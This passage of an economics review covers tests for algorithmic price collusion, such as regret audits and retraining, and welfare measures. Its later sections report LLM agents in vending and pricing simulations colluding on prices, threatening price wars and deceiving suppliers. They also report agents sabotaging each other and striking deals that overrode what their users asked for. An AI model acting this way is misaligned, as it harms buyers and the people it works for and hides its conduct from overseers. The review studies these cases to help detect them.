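This generosity can let a cartel pass the test. In the standard duopoly, a firm with a unit cost of 1.53 would best respond to a rival's price of 1.925 by charging 1.925 too, so an auditor who thinks costs could be anywhere from 1.00 to 1.60 would find no regret in a perfect cartel. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same problem in simulations with Q-learning agents. The agents usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The first agent's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but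 only 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, it would fail if the auditor knew its cost and pass if the auditor thought 0.3 was possible. The researchers suggest that authorities investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry, and that third-party pricing software could log the costs its users enter.

The 2025 paper also relaxes the requirement to try every price. If a seller never charges a price, the auditor assumes it would have sold as much as it did at the next lower price it used, or to every buyer if there is no lower one. The seller passes if its regret is low even under this worst-case assumption. A firm in the standard duopoly that charges 1.473 every period would still fail. The auditor would have to assume that the firm could have won the whole market at a slightly lower price and earned about 0.47, more than twice its actual profit of 0.223. Hartline and colleagues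 accept this because they think the seller is responsible for producing enough evidence.

The audit applies only to what happened in one run, not to the program in general. A seller that flips a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one passes if the competitive one comes up. The researchers prove that the program itself cannot be judged from observable data alone.

### How much data the audit needs

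Both papers give the same bound on the number of periods that is enough for a reliable verdict:

$$T\;\ge\;2\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac1m+1\right)^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of prices on the list, $\bar p$ the highest price, $r$ the regret the authority tolerates, $m$ the program's smallest probability of charging any price, and $\alpha$ the accepted chance of error. In the 2025 version, $m$ covers only the prices the program uses. With this much data, a seller with regret below $r$ will probably pass, and one with regret above $2r$ at every plausible cost will probably fail.

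The test can catch a firm charging the monopoly price in the standard duopoly only if $2r$ is at most 0.074. With 15 prices up to 1.97, at least a 1 percent chance of each price, and a 5 percent chance of error, the bound is about 120 billion periods. At one price per second, that would take nearly 4,000 years. Even a program that chose all its prices at random, which makes the estimates as accurate as possible, would need about 3 billion periods.

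The bound gives a sufficient sample size, so a smaller sample might work in practice. But the audit adds an error margin derived from the same calculation, and this margin determines which sellers pass. In the Q-learning simulation, the researchers ran a million rounds with a 1 percent rate of experimentation and compared the estimated regret with the threshold without adding the margin. By their formula, the margin would have been about 150 per round in a market where no price is above 0.95, so every seller would have failed, including any that were competing. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the sample requirement is large, recommend the audit for online markets with very frequent transactions, and leave a more efficient test as an open problem.

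In a simulated market, a researcher can compute regret exactly from a single run, because the demand formula gives the profit from every alternative price.

*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) also supports this general approach. It recommends statistical tests on data from deployed software, with legal protection for algorithms that pass. It warns against banning every form of implicit information exchange between programs, because such a ban could also rule out algorithms that find competitive prices.

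### High prices without threats

Regret can also detect high prices that a search for punishment would miss. In a mild example from the standard duopoly, firm 1 picks a price of 1.64 and never changes it. Firm 2 can use any program that eventually finds the best price against a constant rival, and it settles at about 1.545. Firm 1 earns 0.237 and firm 2 earns 0.295, compared with 0.223 each at the Nash price. Their average profit gain is 0.38, and neither firm threatens the other.

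Firm 2's regret is zero. Firm 1's is 0.017, because it could have earned more by charging 1.50 while firm 2 charged 1.545. It doesn't charge 1.50, because firm 2 would then lower its own price. Game theorists call firm 1 a Stackelberg leader because it commits to a high price, which gives firm 2 a reason to charge a fairly high one too.

A fixed price wouldn't work with identical products, because the rival would charge slightly less and take every buyer. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that drawing prices at random from a fixed distribution does work. In the paper's market, production costs nothing, total demand is constant and no price can exceed 1, so the monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to zero. One seller, the "learner", runs a no-regret algorithm, and the other, the "optimiser", then looks for a profitable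 strategy against it.

The optimiser can randomise its price so that, for every $p$ between 0.37 ($1/e$) and 1, it charges at least $p$ with probability $0.37/p$. It therefore charges exactly 1 in 37 percent of rounds. The learner wins the buyer when its own price is lower. A price of 0.50 wins 74 percent of the time and earns 0.37 on average, and a price just below 1 wins 37 percent of the time and also earns about 0.37. The learner therefore gains nothing by pricing low, and a slight adjustment to the optimiser's probabilities makes the highest price the most profitable for the learner. When the learner prices close to 1, the optimiser wins the other 63 percent of rounds and also earns 0.37 on average, so buyers pay an average of 0.74.

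Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a result of this kind holds very broadly. The learner can use any no-regret algorithm, and the optimiser only has to earn at least as much as it would by pricing at random. The prices their theorems guarantee are a much smaller fraction of the monopoly price, but the figure of 0.74 matches the level they support with numerical evidence.

The learner also benefits. If the optimiser earns an average of $R$ per round, it must charge more than $R/2$ in at least a fraction $R/2$ of rounds. A seller that always charged $R/2$ would win those rounds and earn an average of at least $R^2/4$ per round. A no-regret algorithm does about as well as any fixed price, so the learner earns at least roughly that much.

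If the learner's algorithm also has vanishing calibrated regret, the optimiser can draw its prices from some fixed distribution that puts the two algorithms in equilibrium, so neither seller could gain by switching to any other algorithm. This result contradicts the view, which the paper attributes to Harrington and to Calvano and colleagues, that high prices need either threats or a failure to optimise.

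A forced price cut would reveal almost nothing here. The optimiser wouldn't react to a cut by the learner, because the optimiser's prices don't depend on the past, and the learner would hardly react to a single cut by the optimiser, because one round barely changes its record. A law against programs that punish price cuts would therefore leave both sellers free to continue. The optimiser doesn't undercut the learner permanently because the learner would then respond. Any program that adapts to its market would do the same, though one could call this an implicit threat.

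This result comes from a model in which buyers never leave the market and each seller can see the probabilities behind the other's prices. The effect is weaker in the standard duopoly, where buyers can refuse to buy and the products differ. It also depends on one seller not competing. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive when both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms in the identical-product market.

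### Is a lone price leader colluding?

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to cover cases like theirs. Hartline (2026) disagrees in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*. He argues that collusion requires at least two complicit parties, and that only the optimiser behaves non-competitively, since the learner does what any good pricing program does when demand is stable. He adds that if the learner were also guilty, a seller facing an optimiser would have no way to price without colluding.

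The regret figures support this division of blame. The learner has almost no regret. The optimiser could have earned nearly 1 per round by slightly undercutting a learner that charges about 1, so its regret is about 0.63. An audit of both sellers would fail only the optimiser. The disagreement is mostly about what to call the result, since both sides accept that the high prices can arise and that calibrated regret would detect them.

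It is harder to decide how to treat a seller that fails the test. Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a review of the field, that a Stackelberg leader looks the same as an ignorant seller that posts a high price without knowing whether it is a good one. In the duopoly example, firm 1 might have calculated that 1.64 was the best price to commit to or picked the number arbitrarily. Hartline concludes that authorities would have to regulate both kinds of seller to ensure competitive prices, and admits that this may be difficult. It would also mean penalising some firms for being bad at pricing. Hartline, Wang and Zhang think few firms would suffer, because software that optimises properly is easy to obtain.

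### Retraining one seller against a frozen rival

*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) proposes a different test for a single seller. The experimenter freezes the strategy of one trained Q-learning agent and makes the other start exploring again from scratch. If the retrained agent learns to earn more than before, Courthoud takes this as a sign that the two had been colluding.

Courthoud wanted a test that doesn't depend on what a program can observe, because he had found that this is a poor guide. In a version of the standard market with closer competition, he trained agents that could see only their own last price. They still reached prices closer to monopoly than to Nash. When he forced one agent to cut its price, the rival couldn't see the cut and kept its own price unchanged. The first agent then briefly lowered its price even further and lost profit, which Courthoud calls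 self-punishment. This behavior persists because an agent late in training rarely experiments twice in a row. It tries a lower price once, follows it with its own bad reaction, and learns to treat the lower price as unprofitable. Retraining exposes the mistake because an agent that experiments freely can learn that it could undercut this rival indefinitely.

Retraining also raised profits when the agents could see each other's prices. As a control, Courthoud fixed the rival's price at the Nash level, and retraining then changed nothing. He concludes that an agent learns to exploit its rival only if the two had been colluding.

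The control is too narrow to support that conclusion, because it doesn't include sellers whose prices are high by mistake. The next table compares the test with regret in the standard duopoly and shows the gain per period that ideal retraining would produce.

| Behaviour of the two firms | Regret | Gain from retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 whatever happens | 0 | 0 |
| Both charge 1.80 whatever happens | 0.037 | 0.037 |
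| Both hold 1.925 with a grim trigger | 0.074 | 0 |

Regret holds the rival's prices fixed, while retraining holds the rival's strategy fixed, including any punishment. A patient agent retrained against a grim trigger would learn to keep its price at 1.925. A perfect cartel would therefore pass Courthoud's test, while two sellers stuck at 1.80 without reacting to each other would fail it. A gain from retraining shows that the rival's strategy can be exploited, either because its punishment is flawed or because it has none.

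The test can still detect collusion between Q-learning agents if their punishments are flawed, but the flaws may be small, as Calvano and colleagues found in their best-response check. Courthoud's baseline agents chose from five prices instead of 15, which may have left larger flaws to exploit.

Retraining is also slow. Courthoud's agents needed about 500,000 to 1.5 million periods to settle, and the retrained agent must go through a new phase of random pricing while its rivals' strategies stay fixed. He considers this infeasible in a real market and offers a version that uses only one firm's past data. For each situation and price, the experimenter takes the firm's most recent profit and the situation that followed, then calculates the best strategy these records imply. The firm's own random experiments provide data on prices it would not normally charge.

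This version takes much less computation than retraining and needs far less data than the regret audit, but it offers no guarantee about errors. The recalculated strategies were consistently more competitive when the agents had been pricing above Nash. But in the market where agents could see each other's prices, the new strategy did not earn significantly more than the old one, and Courthoud suspects that it fitted quirks of the data. Old records are a likely source of these quirks. With his settings, an agent tries a random price only about once in 400 periods by period 1.5 million, so the latest record for a rarely used price may describe a rival that has since changed its strategy.

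## Telling collusion from legitimate cooperation

Sellers can also raise their joint profit by working together in ways that help their customers. Neither the profit gain nor the price index distinguishes this cooperation from a cartel, because both compare the sellers' own results with the Nash and monopoly benchmarks and don't measure the effects on anyone else.

### Two sellers whose products go together

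Suppose one firm sells camera bodies, another sells lenses, and nobody wants one without the other. Economists call such products complements. Production costs nothing, and the share of people who buy the pair is $1-p_1-p_2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices.

Firm 1 earns $p_1(1-p_1-p_2)$, so its best price is $(1-p_2)/2$. Firm 2 faces the same problem, so the only Nash equilibrium is a price of 1/3 each. A single owner would set the price of the pair, $P$, to maximise $P(1-P)$, which gives 1/2 for the pair, or 1/4 for each part.

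| | Nash prices | Joint-profit prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each part | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Price of the pair | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Share of people who buy | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Profit of each firm | 1/9 | 1/8 |
| Consumer surplus | 1/18 | 1/8 |

Consumer surplus is the total amount by which buyers value their purchases above what they pay. When the pair costs 1/2, buyers' gains range from 0 to 1/2 and average 1/4. Half the people buy, so the surplus is 1/8.

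If both firms charge 1/4, the joint-profit price, their profit gain and price index are both 1, the same scores a perfect cartel gets. But 1/4 is below the Nash price, so the two goods together cost a quarter less than at Nash, and consumer surplus is more than twice as high.

When a lens maker raises its price, the camera maker loses sales, so a joint owner lowers both prices. This is the opposite of the coffee duopoly, where a higher price at one seller increases the other's sales and a joint owner raises both prices.

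Regret also gives a misleading result. Against a rival that charges 1/4, a firm would earn the most by charging 3/8, which would raise its profit from 8/64 to 9/64. Each firm therefore has regret equal to 12.5 percent of its profit, and an auditor with a strict enough threshold would fail both for keeping prices low. The crude percentage above the Nash price does better here, because its value of −25 percent at least shows correctly that the firms price below Nash.

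### Measuring what happens to everyone else

In the standard duopoly, the demand formula also determines consumer surplus:

$$CS=\mu\ln\!\left(\sum_j e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}\right)$$

If both prices rise by a tiny amount, buyers as a group lose that amount times the share of people who buy. Adding up these losses from one price to another gives the change in surplus that the formula calculates. Surplus is 0.715 at the Nash price and 0.327 at the monopoly price, a loss of 0.388. As a rough check, the price rises by 0.452 while the share of people who buy falls from 94 to 73 percent, so the loss must be between 0.33 and 0.43.

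The next table shows what changes in each market when the sellers move from Nash prices to joint-profit prices.

| | Camera and lens | Standard duopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' joint profit | +0.028 | +0.229 |
| Consumer surplus | +0.069 | −0.388 |
| Total | +0.097 | −0.159 |

Write $\Delta\Pi$ for the change in the group's profit, $\Delta S$ for the change in the surplus of everyone outside the group, and $\Delta W$ for the change in the total. Since the total is the sum of the other two,

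$$\Delta\Pi=\Delta W-\Delta S$$

A group can therefore gain by creating value, by taking it from outsiders, or both. The camera and lens makers create 0.097 and keep 0.028 of it. The coffee firms take 0.388 from buyers and destroy 0.159 of that in lost sales. The profit gain depends only on $\Delta\Pi$, so researchers need to measure $\Delta S$ as well:

$$\Delta S=\sum_{k\,\text{outside}}\left[u_k(\text{observed})-u_k(\text{Nash})\right]$$

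where $u_k$ is the surplus of outsider $k$.

This number should stay in units of money. Lee's scale for buyers' gains, which sets the monopoly outcome to 0 and the Nash outcome to 1, works in his market, but here it would hide whether buyers gained or lost relative to Nash. The camera and lens makers would score 0, the same as a perfect cartel, although their buyers are better off than at Nash.

Researchers should also report each kind of outsider separately. Suppose two firms in a three-firm version of the standard market maximise their joint profit, while the third maximises its own. The pair charge 1.54 and the third firm 1.43, compared with 1.37 at Nash. Profit rises from 0.120 to 0.146 for each member of the pair and to 0.180 for the third firm, which benefits from the pair's high prices without colluding. Buyers lose 0.124, but the third firm's gain reduces the total loss to outsiders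 to 0.064, about half of what buyers lose.

Some cooperation creates value but also harms buyers. Suppose the two coffee firms share deliveries, which cuts their unit cost from 1 to zero, and also set their prices together. Their joint-profit price would be 1.73. Total surplus would rise by 0.80, but buyers would still lose 0.23 because the price is above 1.473. If the firms shared deliveries but set prices separately, the price would fall to about 0.50 and buyers would gain 0.96. An experimenter can separate the effects of sharing deliveries and joint pricing by letting the agents coordinate on deliveries in one set of runs, on prices in another, and on both in a third.

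Outside a simulation, nobody knows the demand formula, so researchers need indirect evidence. Assad and colleagues inferred from detailed price data when German petrol stations adopted pricing software. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors and, in markets with two stations, only when both had adopted. If the software only helped stations understand demand, margins should also have risen at stations without local competitors. The actual pattern is good evidence that the software weakened competition, though it doesn't show whether the programs punish price cuts.

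The Gemini sellers that stayed at 3.00 in Lee's market show that harm to buyers doesn't prove collusion either. Outsider surplus indicates whether a pricing pattern does damage, but finding out how the pattern arose requires other evidence.

### Punishment can protect low prices

The camera and lens makers have the same incentive problem as a cartel. Each would earn more in a single period by charging 3/8 while the other charges 1/4. If the other firm would respond by charging 1/3 forever, keeping to the low price pays when

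$$\delta\ge\frac{9/64-8/64}{9/64-1/9}=\frac{9}{17}\approx0.53$$

This is higher than the 0.39 that sustains the monopoly price in the coffee market, so the beneficial arrangement is harder to sustain. Two patient agents could learn a reward-punishment strategy in either market. Finding such a strategy shows that the agents' responses support the arrangement, but doesn't show whether outsiders gain or lose.

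The experiment has to change when the products are complements. A forced price cut would help the other seller and reduce the profit of the seller that made it, so there would be nothing to deter. The experimenter should instead force a price rise and measure whether the response makes it unprofitable. Under Harrington's definition, punishment amounts to collusion only when it supports a supracompetitive outcome. A researcher who judged the outcome by profits rather than prices would wrongly classify the camera and lens makers as colluding.

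### Parallel pricing and agreement in competition law

Competition law puts most weight on how the sellers came to charge the same price. Two petrol stations have parallel prices if one raises its price and the other sees the sign and follows, but they have an agreement if the owners phone each other first and settle on the new price. American law prohibits the agreement, and courts condemn price fixing without first measuring how far it raised prices. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the US Supreme Court said that tacit collusion, in which firms share monopoly power by recognising their common interests, is not in itself unlawful.

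Assad and colleagues concluded in 2021, as Harrington had earlier, that algorithms that learn to collude tacitly do not break the law. The reason is partly practical, since a seller can hardly avoid noticing its rivals' posted prices, and a court that banned any response to them would have trouble saying how the seller should price instead.

Software can connect competitors that have no direct contact. Assad and colleagues describe a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competing sellers (the spokes) use the same software provider (the hub). American enforcers have pursued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Daniel Gladd, acting deputy assistant attorney general for criminal enforcement at the Justice Department, said in a speech on the settlement that the concern had "never been the math". In his account, the harm comes from competitors using shared private information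 in place of the independent decisions that antitrust law requires. The settlement therefore restricts real-time inputs and granular outputs, and lets a monitor examine the product.

Tacit collusion in the simulated duopoly falls between parallel pricing and agreement. The Q-learning agents do more than match a rival's posted price. Each responds to undercutting in a way that makes it unprofitable, which is the economic function of a cartel's enforcement. But the agents send no messages, make no promises and pool no private data, and the prices they respond to are visible to any customer. A researcher can therefore demonstrate the harm and the threat of punishment that sustains it without having an agreement to show a court.

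Communication is also a poor measure of harm. If the camera and lens makers discussed their prices and agreed to charge 1/4 each, their customers would benefit.

### What agents do when they can write to each other

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the company Andon Labs, a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. A competitive version, the Arena, puts several models' machines at the same location and lets the models email each other.

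Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices, though less than several earlier Claude models did. In one case, the model considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, accepted the proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. It later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also frequently threatened price wars against agents that abandoned the agreed prices, warning one that it "would bleed out first". These threats are better evidence of enforcement than GPT-4's private notes about avoiding price wars, because rivals receive them and can respond, but they don't show that Opus 4.8 would have carried them out.

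A 34 percent price rise is hard to interpret without benchmarks. In the standard duopoly, the monopoly price is 31 percent above the Nash price. But two coffee firms whose price war had pushed prices down to cost could raise them by 34 percent and still charge only 1.34, well below the Nash price. Opus 4.8 also priced a Coke far above its competitors' prices and kept that price after sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning". The same model can charge a high price because of an agreement or because of bad judgement.

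Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) compared three models over five Arena runs. Only Claude Fable 5 proposed price fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A difference that large would arise by chance about 10 percent of the time, so the ranking is plausible but uncertain. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and it wrote about coordination more than twice as often even after allowing for that.

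Andon Labs identifies cartels by reading which agents propose to fix prices, which accept, and how they explain it in their reasoning. This is close to the legal idea of an agreement, and the intent is often plain. Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". It also planned to supply a competitor at wholesale so that the competitor would depend on it and it could dictate prices. A wholesale deal between rivals can be ordinary cooperation that lowers costs, but here the written plan reveals a different purpose.

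This criterion is weak because an agreement to raise prices may not keep them high. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-coordination schemes and then broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Those agreements would count as collusion based on the written evidence, but buyers may have paid more only briefly. The criterion would also miss agents that matched each other's high prices all year without emailing about it.

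The newest results look better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) finds that none of the three models colluded, although all three deceived their suppliers. But the models met in only four Arena games, and collusion that occurs in about half of all games could still be absent from a sample that small.

Another approach is to score whole conversations. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* gives each simulated auction an illegality score, based on game logs and messages in which agents negotiated price floors and took turns at profitable trades. For example, 75 percent of games with Grok 4 scored 7 or more, compared with 32 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 (both 2025 models). The score ranks how incriminating the conduct looks but doesn't measure how much the other side of the market lost.

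Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also classifies as collusion.

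The explicit price floors are clear evidence of an agreement. The matched prices are much weaker evidence, because competing sellers with identical goods and costs would also charge the same price. One agent put the wholesale price at 10, so a shared price of 10.01 would mean fierce competition, while a shared price of 15 would be far above the Nash price for identical goods. Anthropic doesn't report what the matched prices were or what happened to any agent that undercut the others.

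The agents' similar habits could also have contributed. Anthropic notes that agents built on the same model often make the same choices. In one of its programming experiments, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for a branch of their code. Rerunning the pricing game with the listings board hidden would test this explanation.

The other experiments in the same work show why researchers shouldn't treat communication itself as suspicious. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to search open-source software for security flaws. They specialised, built tools and found 266 flaws. Agents working separately found 21, but they used about a quarter as much computation and searched a narrower part of the code. Within that part, the two methods were about equally efficient. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. Without a way to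 coordinate, they flooded it, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. An agreement to submit fewer requests would have the same form as a cartel's agreement to restrict output, but it would relieve congestion and get more jobs done.

### Did anyone authorise it?

In pricing, coordination can be collusive even if the agents' principals (the people or firms they work for) approved it, rather than the agents arranging it themselves. Two owners who tell their software to fix prices have authorised a cartel, and their buyers pay as much as they would if the programs had started fixing prices without instruction.

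The vending simulations also left it unclear what agents were permitted to do. Opus 4.8 inferred that it could coordinate prices because the simulation let agents message each other and no rule seemed to forbid it. This inference is weak, because an employer who gives staff a telephone has not approved every use of it. TechRepublic reports that agents in the Opus 5 runs could write to a management address, but every message received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened, so the agents had a profit goal but no answer about what they could do to reach it. Some models also recognised that they were in a simulation, and a model that treats the task as a game may regard price fixing as a permitted move, like bluffing at cards.

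Checking whether the principals authorised the cooperation is more useful when it comes at their own expense. Anthropic gave three agents the same program to translate, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They started sabotaging each other's work. In several runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents ended the conflict with a performance contest, and the losers gave up the language their users had asked for. The agent working in Rust, a language likely to do well on speed, had looked for contest rules that seemed neutral but favoured it. No buyer paid more and the fighting stopped, but two users didn't get what they had asked for because of a deal they never saw. In many other runs, agents that reached a truce removed their malicious code, explained the conflicting instructions and asked a human to decide.
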